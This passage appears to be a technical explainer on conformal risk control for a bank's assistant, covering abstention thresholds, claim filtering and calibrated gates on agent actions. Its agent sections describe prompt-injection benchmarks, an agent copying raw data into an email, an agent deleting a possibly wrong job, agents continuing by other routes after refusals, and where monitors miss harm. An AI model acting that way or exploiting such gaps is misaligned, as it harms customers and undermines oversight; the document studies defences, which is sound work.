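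Delay also changes the best cut-off. If waiting for staff costs a customer $2, the cost of declining rises from $4 to $6 and the cut-off under Chow's rule rises from 5% to 7.5%. The assistant should therefore answer some questions it would otherwise pass to staff. An average cost can still mislead, because a customer who needs to know whether a payment will clear today may lose far more than $2 by waiting.

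The calibration counts every referred question as a success, but staff make mistakes too. At a threshold of 0.40, the assistant would release about 380 failures a month. If staff got 4% of the 3,000 referred questions wrong, perhaps because those are harder than average, they would add 120. Customers would then get wrong answers to 2.5% of their questions, although the assistant's marginal risk is 1.9%. The bank should check a sample of the staff's answers as well.

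Some customers may have to wait much more often than others. Suppose a tenth of customers write in a second language, and the assistant passes on 42% of their questions but only 12% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 15%, which doesn't show the difference. A biased score could cause this by rating good answers to second-language customers as risky, in which case a better score would help.

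Even with a perfect score, the model would decline more questions from one group if it failed more often on that group's questions. With a tolerance of 2%, it must decline at least 4.1% of questions from customers for whom its failure rate is 6%, and at least 10.2% from those for whom it is 12%. Raising the threshold for the second group would give them fewer delays but more wrong answers. To reduce both, the bank has to improve the model's answers to their questions.

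## Limiting unsupported claims in written answers

When one claim in a ten-claim answer looks doubtful, the bank can delete it and release the other nine instead of sending the whole question to staff. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to calibrate the cut-off for deleting claims so that a chosen share of the shortened answers contain no errors. They call the method conformal factuality.

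### How conformal factuality works

1. Split each answer into separate claims. A language model usually does this.
2. Give each claim a risk score. In one version, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained the claim. A claim that rarely reappears gets a high risk score.
3. Have reviewers label every claim in the calibration answers as supported or unsupported.
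4. For each calibration answer, find the highest cut-off at which all the surviving claims have support.
5. List these cut-offs from loosest to strictest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration answers.
6. In each new answer, delete the claims that score above the chosen cut-off and join the rest into readable text.

Suppose the bank has only five calibration answers and, to keep the arithmetic visible, tolerates a failure rate of 40%.

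| Answer (invented example) | Scores of supported claims | Scores of unsupported claims | Highest safe cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 | None | 1.00 |
| B | 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.04, 0.20, 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.11, 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The position is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, which rounds up to 4, so the cut-off is the fourth from the loosest, 0.40. At that cut-off, answers A to D keep only supported claims, though D also loses a supported claim that scored 0.48. Answer E still contains its unsupported claim.

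A customer then asks about a charge, and the assistant drafts three claims: a replacement card costs $10 (risk score 0.09), the bank charged the fee on March 3 (0.16), and the bank will refund it within five days (0.62). The filter deletes the third claim, and the customer receives the first two.

The guarantee comes from exchangeability, which makes the new answer's unknown highest safe cut-off equally likely to fall in any of the six positions around the five known ones. In four of those positions, it is at least as loose as 0.40, so the filtered answer has at least a 4/6, or 67%, probability of containing no unsupported claims.

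Five answers are too few for a useful guarantee, because even the strictest of the five cut-offs gives only 5/6, or 83%. The result also depends heavily on which five answers the bank labelled. At the fourth cut-off, the true failure rate averages 33% across calibration sets, but it is above 50% in about one set in five. The method amounts to conformal risk control with a loss of 1 whenever an unsupported claim remains in the answer, so it needs as many labelled answers as a whole-answer threshold does.

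Reviewers label each claim once instead of judging every possible shortened version of an answer. This shortcut relies on the surviving claims being joined into text without any being added or dropped. A language model usually does the joining too, and it might invent a connection between two sentences. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest giving users the list of surviving claims alongside the text so they can check it.

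### Whole answers or shares of claims

Conformal factuality guarantees that an answer contains no unsupported claims with probability 1 − α. A weaker guarantee is that, on average, at most a share α of the released claims are unsupported. The first guarantee implies the second, but not the reverse, because many answers can each contain a small share of unsupported claims.

The share is also harder to control because, like selective risk, it can rise as the filter gets stricter, so the ordinary theorem for conformal risk control doesn't cover it. *Conformal Policy Control* proves a version that does, and in its test on medical questions this version kept more of the true claims than existing methods. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies risk control to claims about images. In one example, a model made six claims about a photograph of baseball players, and the filter removed only the two false ones.

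The whole-answer promise suits the bank's account tier, because one wrong sentence about a balance can do all the harm and the budget of 400 is measured in answers. The share promise suits general explanations better, because customers can use each sentence separately and the harm grows with the number of wrong ones. But the bank derived its 5% tolerance from the harm done by a flawed answer. If it limited the share of wrong claims to 5% instead, and each released answer had ten claims, up to 15,000 of its 30,000 general answers could be flawed. To keep flawed answers within 5%, it would have to limit the share to 0.5%. Neither promise helps with refunds, because the bank can't issue a refund with the doubtful part removed.

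Mohri and Hashimoto also tested an intermediate guarantee, which requires at least a set fraction of the claims left in an answer after filtering to be true. They set the fraction at 70% for biographies and 90% for search questions. They found that the filter deleted fewer claims, but judged the improvement small.

### How much of the answer survives

In their main experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto took GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. FActScore contains requests for short biographies, Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, and MATH contains competition problems. Without filtering, 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the other two datasets, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points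 and removed about a quarter of the claims for Natural Questions and a tenth for MATH.

They repeatedly calibrated on a random half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The average error rate followed the target closely, but the rate on single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 25 calibration answers, the lowest tolerance the theorem allows is 3.8%, so this experiment couldn't have tested the bank's 2% tolerance.

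In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tried to fix two weaknesses: the loss of content and an error rate that differs between topics. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and grouped the people by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. With one cut-off for everyone, filtered answers about obscure people were much more likely to contain errors. They then let the cut-off depend on features of the question. The error rate stayed near the target in every group, because the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also aims for a guarantee that holds within each group.

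Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing claim scores to keep more of each answer. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. They also let the target vary by question. When they asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Their system chooses a level intended to preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports that level with the answer. On the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors.

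A reported level of 63% is accurate, but it leaves a 37% chance that the answer contains an unsupported claim, so the bank couldn't release the answer under a 2% tolerance. The bank could use the reported level to decide which questions to send to staff. The approach also needs scores that separate true claims from false ones. On the biographies, the scores did this so poorly that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer. They say this may suit tasks where errors do little harm, such as suggesting ideas for a holiday.

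### Empty answers count as successes

A filter that deletes every claim in an answer also removes every unsupported one, so it gets a perfect score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, examined how much this inflates results. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question. They used larger samples from the same three benchmarks as Mohri and Hashimoto, and gave the model reference material meant to be sufficient for a correct answer, which kept retrieval failures out of the results.

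They added four measures of usefulness:

- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous factuality:** the share of non-empty answers in which every surviving claim is true.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers with enough correct information to resolve the question.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the same share, counting only answers that had enough information before filtering.

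The last measure distinguishes information the filter removed from information missing in the original answer. At high targets, the filter deleted most of the true claims with every claim score tested, and it left many answers empty.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests claim filtering on questions that need several rounds of retrieval, where the first documents found determine what the system looks for next. Rehman and Yeh ran Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had support for every claim. With a 95% target, this rose to 96% to 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 49% to 90% of answers were empty.

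The results for GPT-4o mini show how differently the same target can work on two datasets.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Non-empty answers fully supported | TriviaQA: non-empty | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 85% | 46% | 74% | 85% | 86% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target gave users fewer but more reliable answers. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% removed every claim from most of the answers that still had any, and the rest were no more reliable. More than a quarter of the answers users would have seen contained an unsupported claim. The method still met its target because empty answers, which contain no unsupported claims, count toward marginal risk but not selective risk, as declined questions do.

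The claim score probably explains some of this. It multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and a claim with one wrong date resembles the document almost as closely as a correct one does. The calibration sets also had only 30 answers each. With a 95% target, the rule has to use the strictest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single bad answer can remove every claim from most other answers. At that target, only about three of the 30 test answers for Natural Questions kept any claims in a typical split, so the 72% is imprecise.

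The bank could expect its filter to remove less than the filters in these experiments did, because only 5% of answers in its calibration sample contained an unsupported claim, compared with 24% to 44% of unfiltered answers in the experiments. But the bank's target for account answers is 98%, and Rehman and Yeh tested targets only up to 95%. The bank should measure its non-empty rate before launch and send every emptied answer to staff, which adds to their workload.

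### Choosing what scores the claims

Chen and colleagues asked language models of different sizes to rate their confidence in a claim, and found that larger models weren't always better scorers. Larger Llama models did better, larger Qwen3 models did worse, and the SmolLM2 family showed no pattern. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Showing the scorer the reference text also let the filter keep more true claims. Telling the scorer to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

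They also tested entailment models, which are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, a version of DeBERTa with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. This is unsurprising, because a correct step in a solution may not appear in the reference text.

The paper reports that entailment models reduce computation by a factor of more than 100. Its estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight model from OpenAI. Averaging five ratings from the larger model would account for the rest. Either reduction matters to the bank, which would have to score about 200,000 claims a month if its 20,000 account answers had ten claims each. Most account answers restate a record, so an entailment model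 is a sensible first choice.

The labels limit what any of these scores can achieve. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to label claims and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims. It agreed with the students 76.5% and 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The model was about as good at labeling as one student, but a 2% guarantee based on labels this noisy would be weak evidence of the true error rate.

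### Mismatched calibration data and inserted errors

Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. In one test, they filtered answers from small open-weight models using a cut-off calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 data. Factuality fell below the target, especially on mathematics and at high targets. When they calibrated on 50 questions answered by the model under test, factuality stayed close to the target. With one model, some entailment scores seemed to work despite the mismatch, but they did so by deleting many more true claims, and they failed with another model. A bank that replaces its assistant's model should therefore expect its old cut-off to fail, even if customers ask the same questions.

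In a second test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those that a model rated as something it might have produced. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, and on mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%. This change is harsher than most deployed models will encounter, because it puts false claims in nearly every answer and uses only those a model rated as plausible. A similar change could happen if someone planted false statements in the documents an assistant reads.

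Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well brought factuality back to the target, as long as their share was at least as large as in the test set. It also left many more answers empty, because the scores didn't separate the planted claims from true ones. Nobody knows the right share in advance, and factuality stayed far below the target when the guess was too low.

### Steering the answer instead of deleting from it

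Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, choose among complete answers and leave their text alone. In their experiments a model writes 20 drafts for each question. A second model scores each claim by how likely it is to be true if the earlier claims are true, and the product of these scores rates the whole draft. The system then picks at random from the drafts that score above a threshold, with a fixed weight β on saying that it doesn't know:

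chance of declining = β / (β + (1 − β) × share of drafts that pass)

With β set to 0.1, the system declines 10% of the time when all 20 drafts pass, 53% of the time when two pass, and always when none pass. The model therefore gives full answers to questions it handles well and mostly declines the rest, whereas a claim filter shortens answers to both kinds of question.

Calibration sets the threshold so that the expected share of responses with a false claim is at most α, counting "I don't know" as a success. A stricter threshold can remove a correct draft and leave wrong ones, so the researchers use the worst-loss correction suggested in the original paper on conformal risk control. The guarantee applies when the system chooses among drafts it has already written. For a new draft from the same model, it holds only in the limit as the number of drafts grows.

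They compared posterior sampling with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, the filter left a very large share of solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Posterior sampling left far fewer incomplete, and the share of its attempted problems with a complete and correct solution rose as the target increased.

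Results for the biographies were more mixed. A judge model preferred the answers from posterior sampling when the comparison included only attempted answers, but it preferred the filter once refusals counted. Attempted biographies were also slightly more likely to contain false claims. Emmenegger and colleagues explain that sampling can favour good drafts only if the model sometimes writes them, and it may never do so for a person about whom it has little information.

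The method would be expensive for the bank because each question needs 20 drafts, and reviewers have to label all 19,980 drafts for the 999 calibration questions. At a β of 0.1, it would also decline to answer at least 2,000 of the 20,000 monthly account questions, even if every draft passed. It makes most sense for answers whose parts depend on each other, such as an explanation of how the bank calculated a customer's interest.

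### What filtering cannot fix

A filter can't add a fact the model left out. If a customer asks how to close an account and the answer omits the closing fee, the filter may still pass it unchanged because every claim in it has support. Filtering can also create an omission. Suppose an answer says the bank refunds late fees, and then that it does so only once a year. If the filter removes the second claim because of its high risk score, the customer receives only the first, which is supported but misleading. The bank can make this less likely by telling the splitting model to keep a rule and its conditions in one claim.

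Deleting a claim can also ruin reasoning that depended on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model worked on a problem about points on a straight line by calculating the slope in two ways and setting the results equal. The filter removed the later steps that were wrong, but it also removed the second slope. The remaining claims were all true, but the solution no longer made sense because it referred to an equation the reader had never seen.

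One remedy uses GPT-4o to map which claims depend on which others, and keeps a claim only if everything it depends on is also kept. In tests of this method, 90% of filtered solutions were both true and coherent, and the filter kept at least 80% of the claims. The method's guarantee assumes that the map is right, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

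The filter doesn't detect errors in the evidence itself. If the bank's fee table is out of date, reviewers who rely on it will label a claim that repeats an outdated fee as supported, so even perfect calibration won't make the filter remove the claim. The bank has to look for such errors separately, for instance by giving each record an expiry date and checking a sample of released answers against the systems that charge the fees.

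## Limiting unsafe actions by agents

The bank can check a whole written answer before the customer sees any of it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by operating other software. It acts one step at a time, and each action has usually taken effect before the agent proposes the next. Later actions depend on earlier ones, and several actions can together cause harm even if each would pass a check on its own.

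*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the email is a violation only because of the earlier copying.

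Agents also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that a user had told to "cancel my job". It picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been someone else's. The bank's assistant might issue a refund, get no confirmation because the connection timed out, and issue it again. The bank would then have paid twice, even though each refund would look correct by itself.

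### A gate calibrated on whole episodes

The Conformal Agent Risk Budget, which Yu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, limits the harm in an episode, meaning one complete run of the agent on a task. It works as follows:

1. The team writes down which events count as harm. A ledger records any that occur.
2. Before each action, a scorer gives the proposal a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the proposal and some or all of the history.
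3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the action goes ahead. At the first proposal above the threshold, the gate stops the agent and hands the task to a person or an isolated test environment.
4. The episode's loss is 1 if any harmful event happened before the stop, and 0 otherwise.
5. To calibrate, the team replays logged episodes at each candidate threshold and applies the ordinary rule of conformal risk control to their losses.

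Suppose a customer of the bank disputes a card payment to a shop.

| Step | Proposed action (invented example) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer's record | 0.05 |
| 2 | Read the disputed payment | 0.10 |
| 3 | Copy the account number into a case note | 0.35 |
| 4 | Look up the shop's email address | 0.10 |
| 5 | Email the case note to the shop | 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.30 stops the assistant before step 3, and one of 0.50 stops it before step 5. A threshold of 0.70 never stops it, so the account number leaves the bank and the loss is 1.

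Raising the threshold never stops the agent earlier, and a harmful event counts toward the loss even if the agent later repairs the damage. The loss therefore never falls as the threshold rises, as ordinary conformal risk control requires. This would no longer hold if the bank cancelled the loss for damage the agent repaired. Raising the threshold could then lower the loss, because an agent that would have been stopped after sending a wrong refund could go on to reverse it.

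The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable. Single steps are not exchangeable, because an agent opens a record before it issues a refund, and a misreading at step 2 can spoil every later step. Whole episodes can be exchangeable if their tasks come from the same kind of traffic, however the steps within each episode depend on each other. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also proves its guarantee for exchangeable episodes. Each episode counts as only one calibration case, as does a conversation with several answers.

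The loss is the same for a conversation with three bad refunds as for a conversation with one, but the bank's budget is based on the number of bad refunds. The simplest fix is to allow at most one refund per conversation. With 4,000 refund conversations a month, a tolerance of 0.1% per conversation then limits the expected number of bad refunds to four a month.

### Harm per step and harm per episode

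Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. They logged 984 episodes without the gate for each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They split each set at random into 492 episodes for calibration and 492 for testing, and repeated the split 200 times. The ledger covered leaks of private data, security events, and unwanted financial, irreversible or social actions.

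For comparison, they calibrated another gate on the rate of harmful steps. An episode with harm counted as 1 divided by the number of actions the agent executed, and one without harm counted as 0.

| Model | Limit on step rate | Measured step rate | Episodes with harm | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
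| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step rate was within its limit at all four settings, but at three of them the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no gate. Judging from these figures, harmful episodes typically had about five actions, so even in short tasks the step rate was only about a fifth of the share of episodes with harm. The gap is larger in longer tasks. An agent that did harm at the last step of 90% of its 20-action tasks would have a step rate of only 4.5%.

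This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the step-rate gate scored each proposal without any history, while the others could use earlier records. This difference probably doesn't explain the results in the three settings, since the step rate there was within its limit even without a gate.

Gates calibrated on episodes kept average harm within the budget in every test but blocked a lot of useful work. The table gives results for a version whose scorer received a random selection of earlier records.

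| Budget | Qwen2.5: episodes with harm | Qwen2.5: episodes stopped | Qwen2.5: tasks completed | Qwen3: episodes with harm | Qwen3: episodes stopped | Qwen3: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 43.6% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

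At the strictest budget, 5%, the gate stopped almost every episode, but some stops came too late. It stopped 99.2% of Qwen3's episodes, yet 4.1% of the model's episodes still had a harmful event, so most of those events must have happened before the stop. The bank's tolerance for refunds is 25 times stricter than this budget, and 492 calibration episodes can't support a tolerance below about 0.2%.

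Yu and colleagues propose G-CARB, a gate that shows its scorer only the records that link a private source to the proposed action, such as the reading of a certificate and the note it was copied into. With a 5% budget, Qwen2.5's task completion rate was about ten percentage points higher under G-CARB than under a gate that used the full history. But a control that used an equal number of randomly chosen records worked about as well, so the gain seems to come from showing the scorer less. The scorer adds fixed points for things like an earlier private read, even if they are unrelated to the proposed action, so leaving out almost any records tends to lower the score.

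The links did help in artificial episodes where private data sometimes appeared beside an unrelated public message. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while using the full history stopped a third of them and using random records stopped two thirds. Yu and colleagues built the episodes to contain this pattern, so the results show that the idea can work but not how often it would matter in practice.

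The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors. The scorer can also miss a leak if it can't detect the connection. In a test that removed both the recorded links between steps and the exact matching text, harm returned to its level without a gate.

### Why replay stops being valid after an intervention

Replay works up to the gate's first refusal, because the agent can't notice the gate before then and would have read the same material and proposed the same actions without it. After a refusal, the log shows what the agent did when nobody stopped it, which is little evidence of what it would do once stopped. If the agent receives a warning or an edited prompt before the refusal, the log becomes unreliable from that earlier point.

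Many deployed gates let the agent continue after they refuse an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. The system turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

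The team can't calibrate a system like this from logs recorded without the gate, so it would need new runs with the gate switched on. The loss also may not be monotone in the threshold, because at a lower threshold the gate blocks actions earlier, which might push the agent onto a worse route. The team would therefore need a method such as Learn then Test, which doesn't require a monotone loss.

The bank could avoid this by passing the conversation to staff at the first refusal. It would still need logs, and collecting them by running the assistant on real customers without a gate causes harm. If 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, logging 999 refund conversations would use about two and a half months' error budget. A test environment avoids that harm, but its episodes may not be exchangeable with real ones.

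Yu and colleagues also ran the gate live on 64 episodes. Its decisions matched an offline recalculation for all 135 proposals, which confirms that the software behaves consistently but doesn't test the guarantee. The gate stopped seven of the 16 episodes that contained no attack.

### Scoring single actions on a phone

CORA, Feng and colleagues' system for phone agents, limits harm per action. A trained model called the Guardian scores each action's risk using the current screen and the user's original goal. CORA freezes that goal so that text on the screen can't replace it. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

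With a 5% budget and 1,075 held-out steps, CORA executed 90.0% of the proposed actions, and harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of all steps. In a separate comparison with the same threshold and number of steps, it executed 93.3%, and the harmful share was 5.7%, above the budget. CORA executed 36 more actions this time, and the count of harmful executed actions was 35 higher, probably because the Diagnostician released actions the Guardian had rejected. The conformal guarantee applies to the threshold, so it doesn't cover actions that a later stage releases.

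On 150 tasks designed to elicit harmful actions, CORA executed a harmful action at 4.4% of steps, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM alone, the phone agent it builds on. As a share of executed actions, however, harmful actions were less common with CORA, at 5.3% compared with 6.4%. The paper defines CORA's "goal achievement rate" of 79.8% as the share of steps executed, so it doesn't show that the agent finished its tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM six, but that is too few tasks to show which is better.

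Reviewers labelled each step from the goal, the current screen and the proposed action, without seeing what happened later. This makes labelling easier, but reviewers can miss harm that builds up over several steps, such as the invoice email. Even with correct labels, a small failure rate per step adds up over a task. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk more finely, with a separate budget for each kind of argument in a tool call.

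### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

A team that already has a safe agent can limit how far a new version departs from it. *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does this with a cap, β, on how much more likely an action may become. A policy here is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. The new policy's probability for each action becomes

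the smaller of (new probability) and (β × safe probability)

and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose that in one situation the bank's current assistant issues a refund 2% of the time and passes the case to staff 98% of the time. A new version would issue a refund 40% of the time and pass the case to staff 60% of the time. With β = 2, the cap reduces the refund probability to 4%, twice the current rate, and leaves the handover probability at 60%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become about 6% and 94%. With β = 20, the refund cap rises to 40% and no longer restricts the new version. If the current assistant never takes an action, no value of β allows the new version to take it.

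To choose β, the team takes labelled cases from the safe policy and gives more weight to actions the capped policy would take more often. It starts with a small β and raises it until the weighted average loss, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed α. It then uses the last β that kept this total within α.

The guarantee is slightly looser than in ordinary conformal risk control, because changing the policy can make the loss go up or down. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of at most 50%, the expected loss is at most

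α + (1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were swapped for another. If ε were 1%, a tolerance of 2% would guarantee only about 3%, and a tolerance of 0.1% would guarantee only 1.1%.

The method also assumes that the safe policy meets the tolerance, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that the team can calculate how likely each version is to take a given action. A bank that rents its model from another company may not have access to those probabilities. Computing the exact weights takes too much computing power, so the experiments approximated them.

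Those experiments didn't involve agents with tools. In one, the method chose training data for prediction models and kept violations near a 20% limit. In another, a small language model designed sequences in an artificial test modelled on biological design, and the share of invalid designs rose above 80% without the cap. The method therefore looks most useful for releasing a new version of an assistant with a good record, but it has not yet been shown to work for refunds.

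### Gates, fixed permissions and human approval

A statistical gate can take context into account, but it lets some unsafe actions through. Anthropic uses fixed rules to allow routine actions and a classifier to screen the rest. On 10,000 real actions, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

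Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous commands than an automated classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

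What reviewers see also affects how many unsafe requests they approve. In a study of 80 volunteers by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps. A display that connected the relevant steps lowered this to 24.2%, though the difference between the display and the log could be due to chance. Reviewers took about twice as long with the display as with the ordinary prompt. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a bank employee would be when nearly every refund is fine.

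Fixed permissions are reliable only if they decide an action without asking a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, while people who first wrote their own rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers set 81% of their rules to "ask", and 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group did so because a person approved them. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered.

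Fixed rules can also cover several steps if software records where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces each file back to its sources and checks it against the user's restrictions without using a language model. When it blocked anything suspicious or unclear, one agent's unsafe runs fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Such systems remain uncommon. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that combined low effort for users with formally specified rules and deterministic enforcement.

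The bank should use fixed permissions wherever its records can settle whether an action is allowed, for example by showing whether a charge has already been refunded or an account belongs to the customer. This matters most when a mistake is irreversible. A statistical gate suits frequent actions that need judgement, if mistakes are recoverable and the tolerance is loose enough to calibrate. Human approval is best for rare, costly actions that depend on what the customer meant, because reviewers with few requests can take time over each.

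For refunds, the bank needs more than one of these. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 refunds its assistant proposes each month are wrong. A gate that missed 17% of them would let about seven through, against a budget of four. If fixed rules first removed 24 of the 40, by catching duplicates and wrong accounts, the same miss rate would let about three through. But the rules would probably remove the easiest cases, so the gate might miss a larger share of the rest. To stay within budget, it could miss at most a quarter of those 16.

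## Making the limit hold in every tier

The refund budget of four failures a month protects customers only if the bank enforces it separately. If the bank instead set a single 2% limit for everything the assistant does, it would allow 1,080 failures across 54,000 monthly events, regardless of type. Only 4,000 of those events are refunds. If all the failures were refunds, 27% of refunds would fail and the bank would still meet its limit.

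### How an overall limit dilutes a rare tier

Write p for a tier's share of all events and V for its failure rate. The tier adds p × V to the overall failure rate, and the other tiers can't add less than zero. If the overall rate is at most α, then

p × V ≤ α, so V ≤ α / p

Rahman and colleagues prove this bound and point out that a tier reaches it when all the failures occur in that tier. With an overall limit of 2%, the bank's general answers could fail up to 3.6% of the time, its account answers 5.4% and its refunds 27%. The rarest tier gets the weakest protection, and at the bank that tier is refunds, where a failure also does the most harm.

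Even if failures were spread evenly across tiers, at 2% in each, the bank would issue 80 bad refunds a month, 20 times its budget.

The bank could fix this by tightening the overall limit, but the limit would then be far stricter than general answers need. To guarantee a refund failure rate of 0.1%, the bank would need an overall limit of 0.1% × 7.4%, or 0.0074%. That allows about four failures in all 54,000 events, although the bank is willing to accept 1,500 in general answers alone.

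### A separate threshold for each tier

The alternative is to calibrate within groups, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. Each tier gets its own calibration set, tolerance and threshold, and the bank applies the ordinary rule of conformal risk control to each tier separately.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the expected loss on the next case in each tier is then at most that tier's tolerance. If all the cases are exchangeable, the cases within each tier are too, so the ordinary proof applies to each tier separately.

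Separate thresholds also keep working when the mix of tiers changes, as long as the cases within each tier stay similar, whereas a single threshold may not. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a single threshold exceeded a 10% limit in at most about 11% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same, but in up to 47% when it changed.

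Each tier needs enough labelled cases for its own tolerance. Refunds need at least 999 for the average guarantee and at least 2,995 for the guarantee at 95% confidence. The bank should sample each tier separately, because it would have to label about 13,500 events from a random sample of all its traffic to get 999 refunds.

A different formula can't lower the minimum. Suppose a rule releases a refund after seeing 998 that were all good. Now imagine 999 refunds in random order, exactly one of which is bad but scores low enough to be released. The bad refund comes last one time in 999, and the rule then releases it, so the failure rate is just above 0.1%. Aldirawi and Guo use this argument to show that any fixed rule relying only on the tier's own cases has to choose the safest setting with only 998 cases. To do better, the bank needs more cases or information from outside the tier.

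### Separate limits within a tool call

In July 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on the arguments of tool calls. They gave each argument a role, such as "target" for the recipient of an email or payment, "credential" for a password or key, and "content" for the body of a message. An argument counts as violated if text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, changed it against the user's intent. They set a separate threshold and limit for each role.

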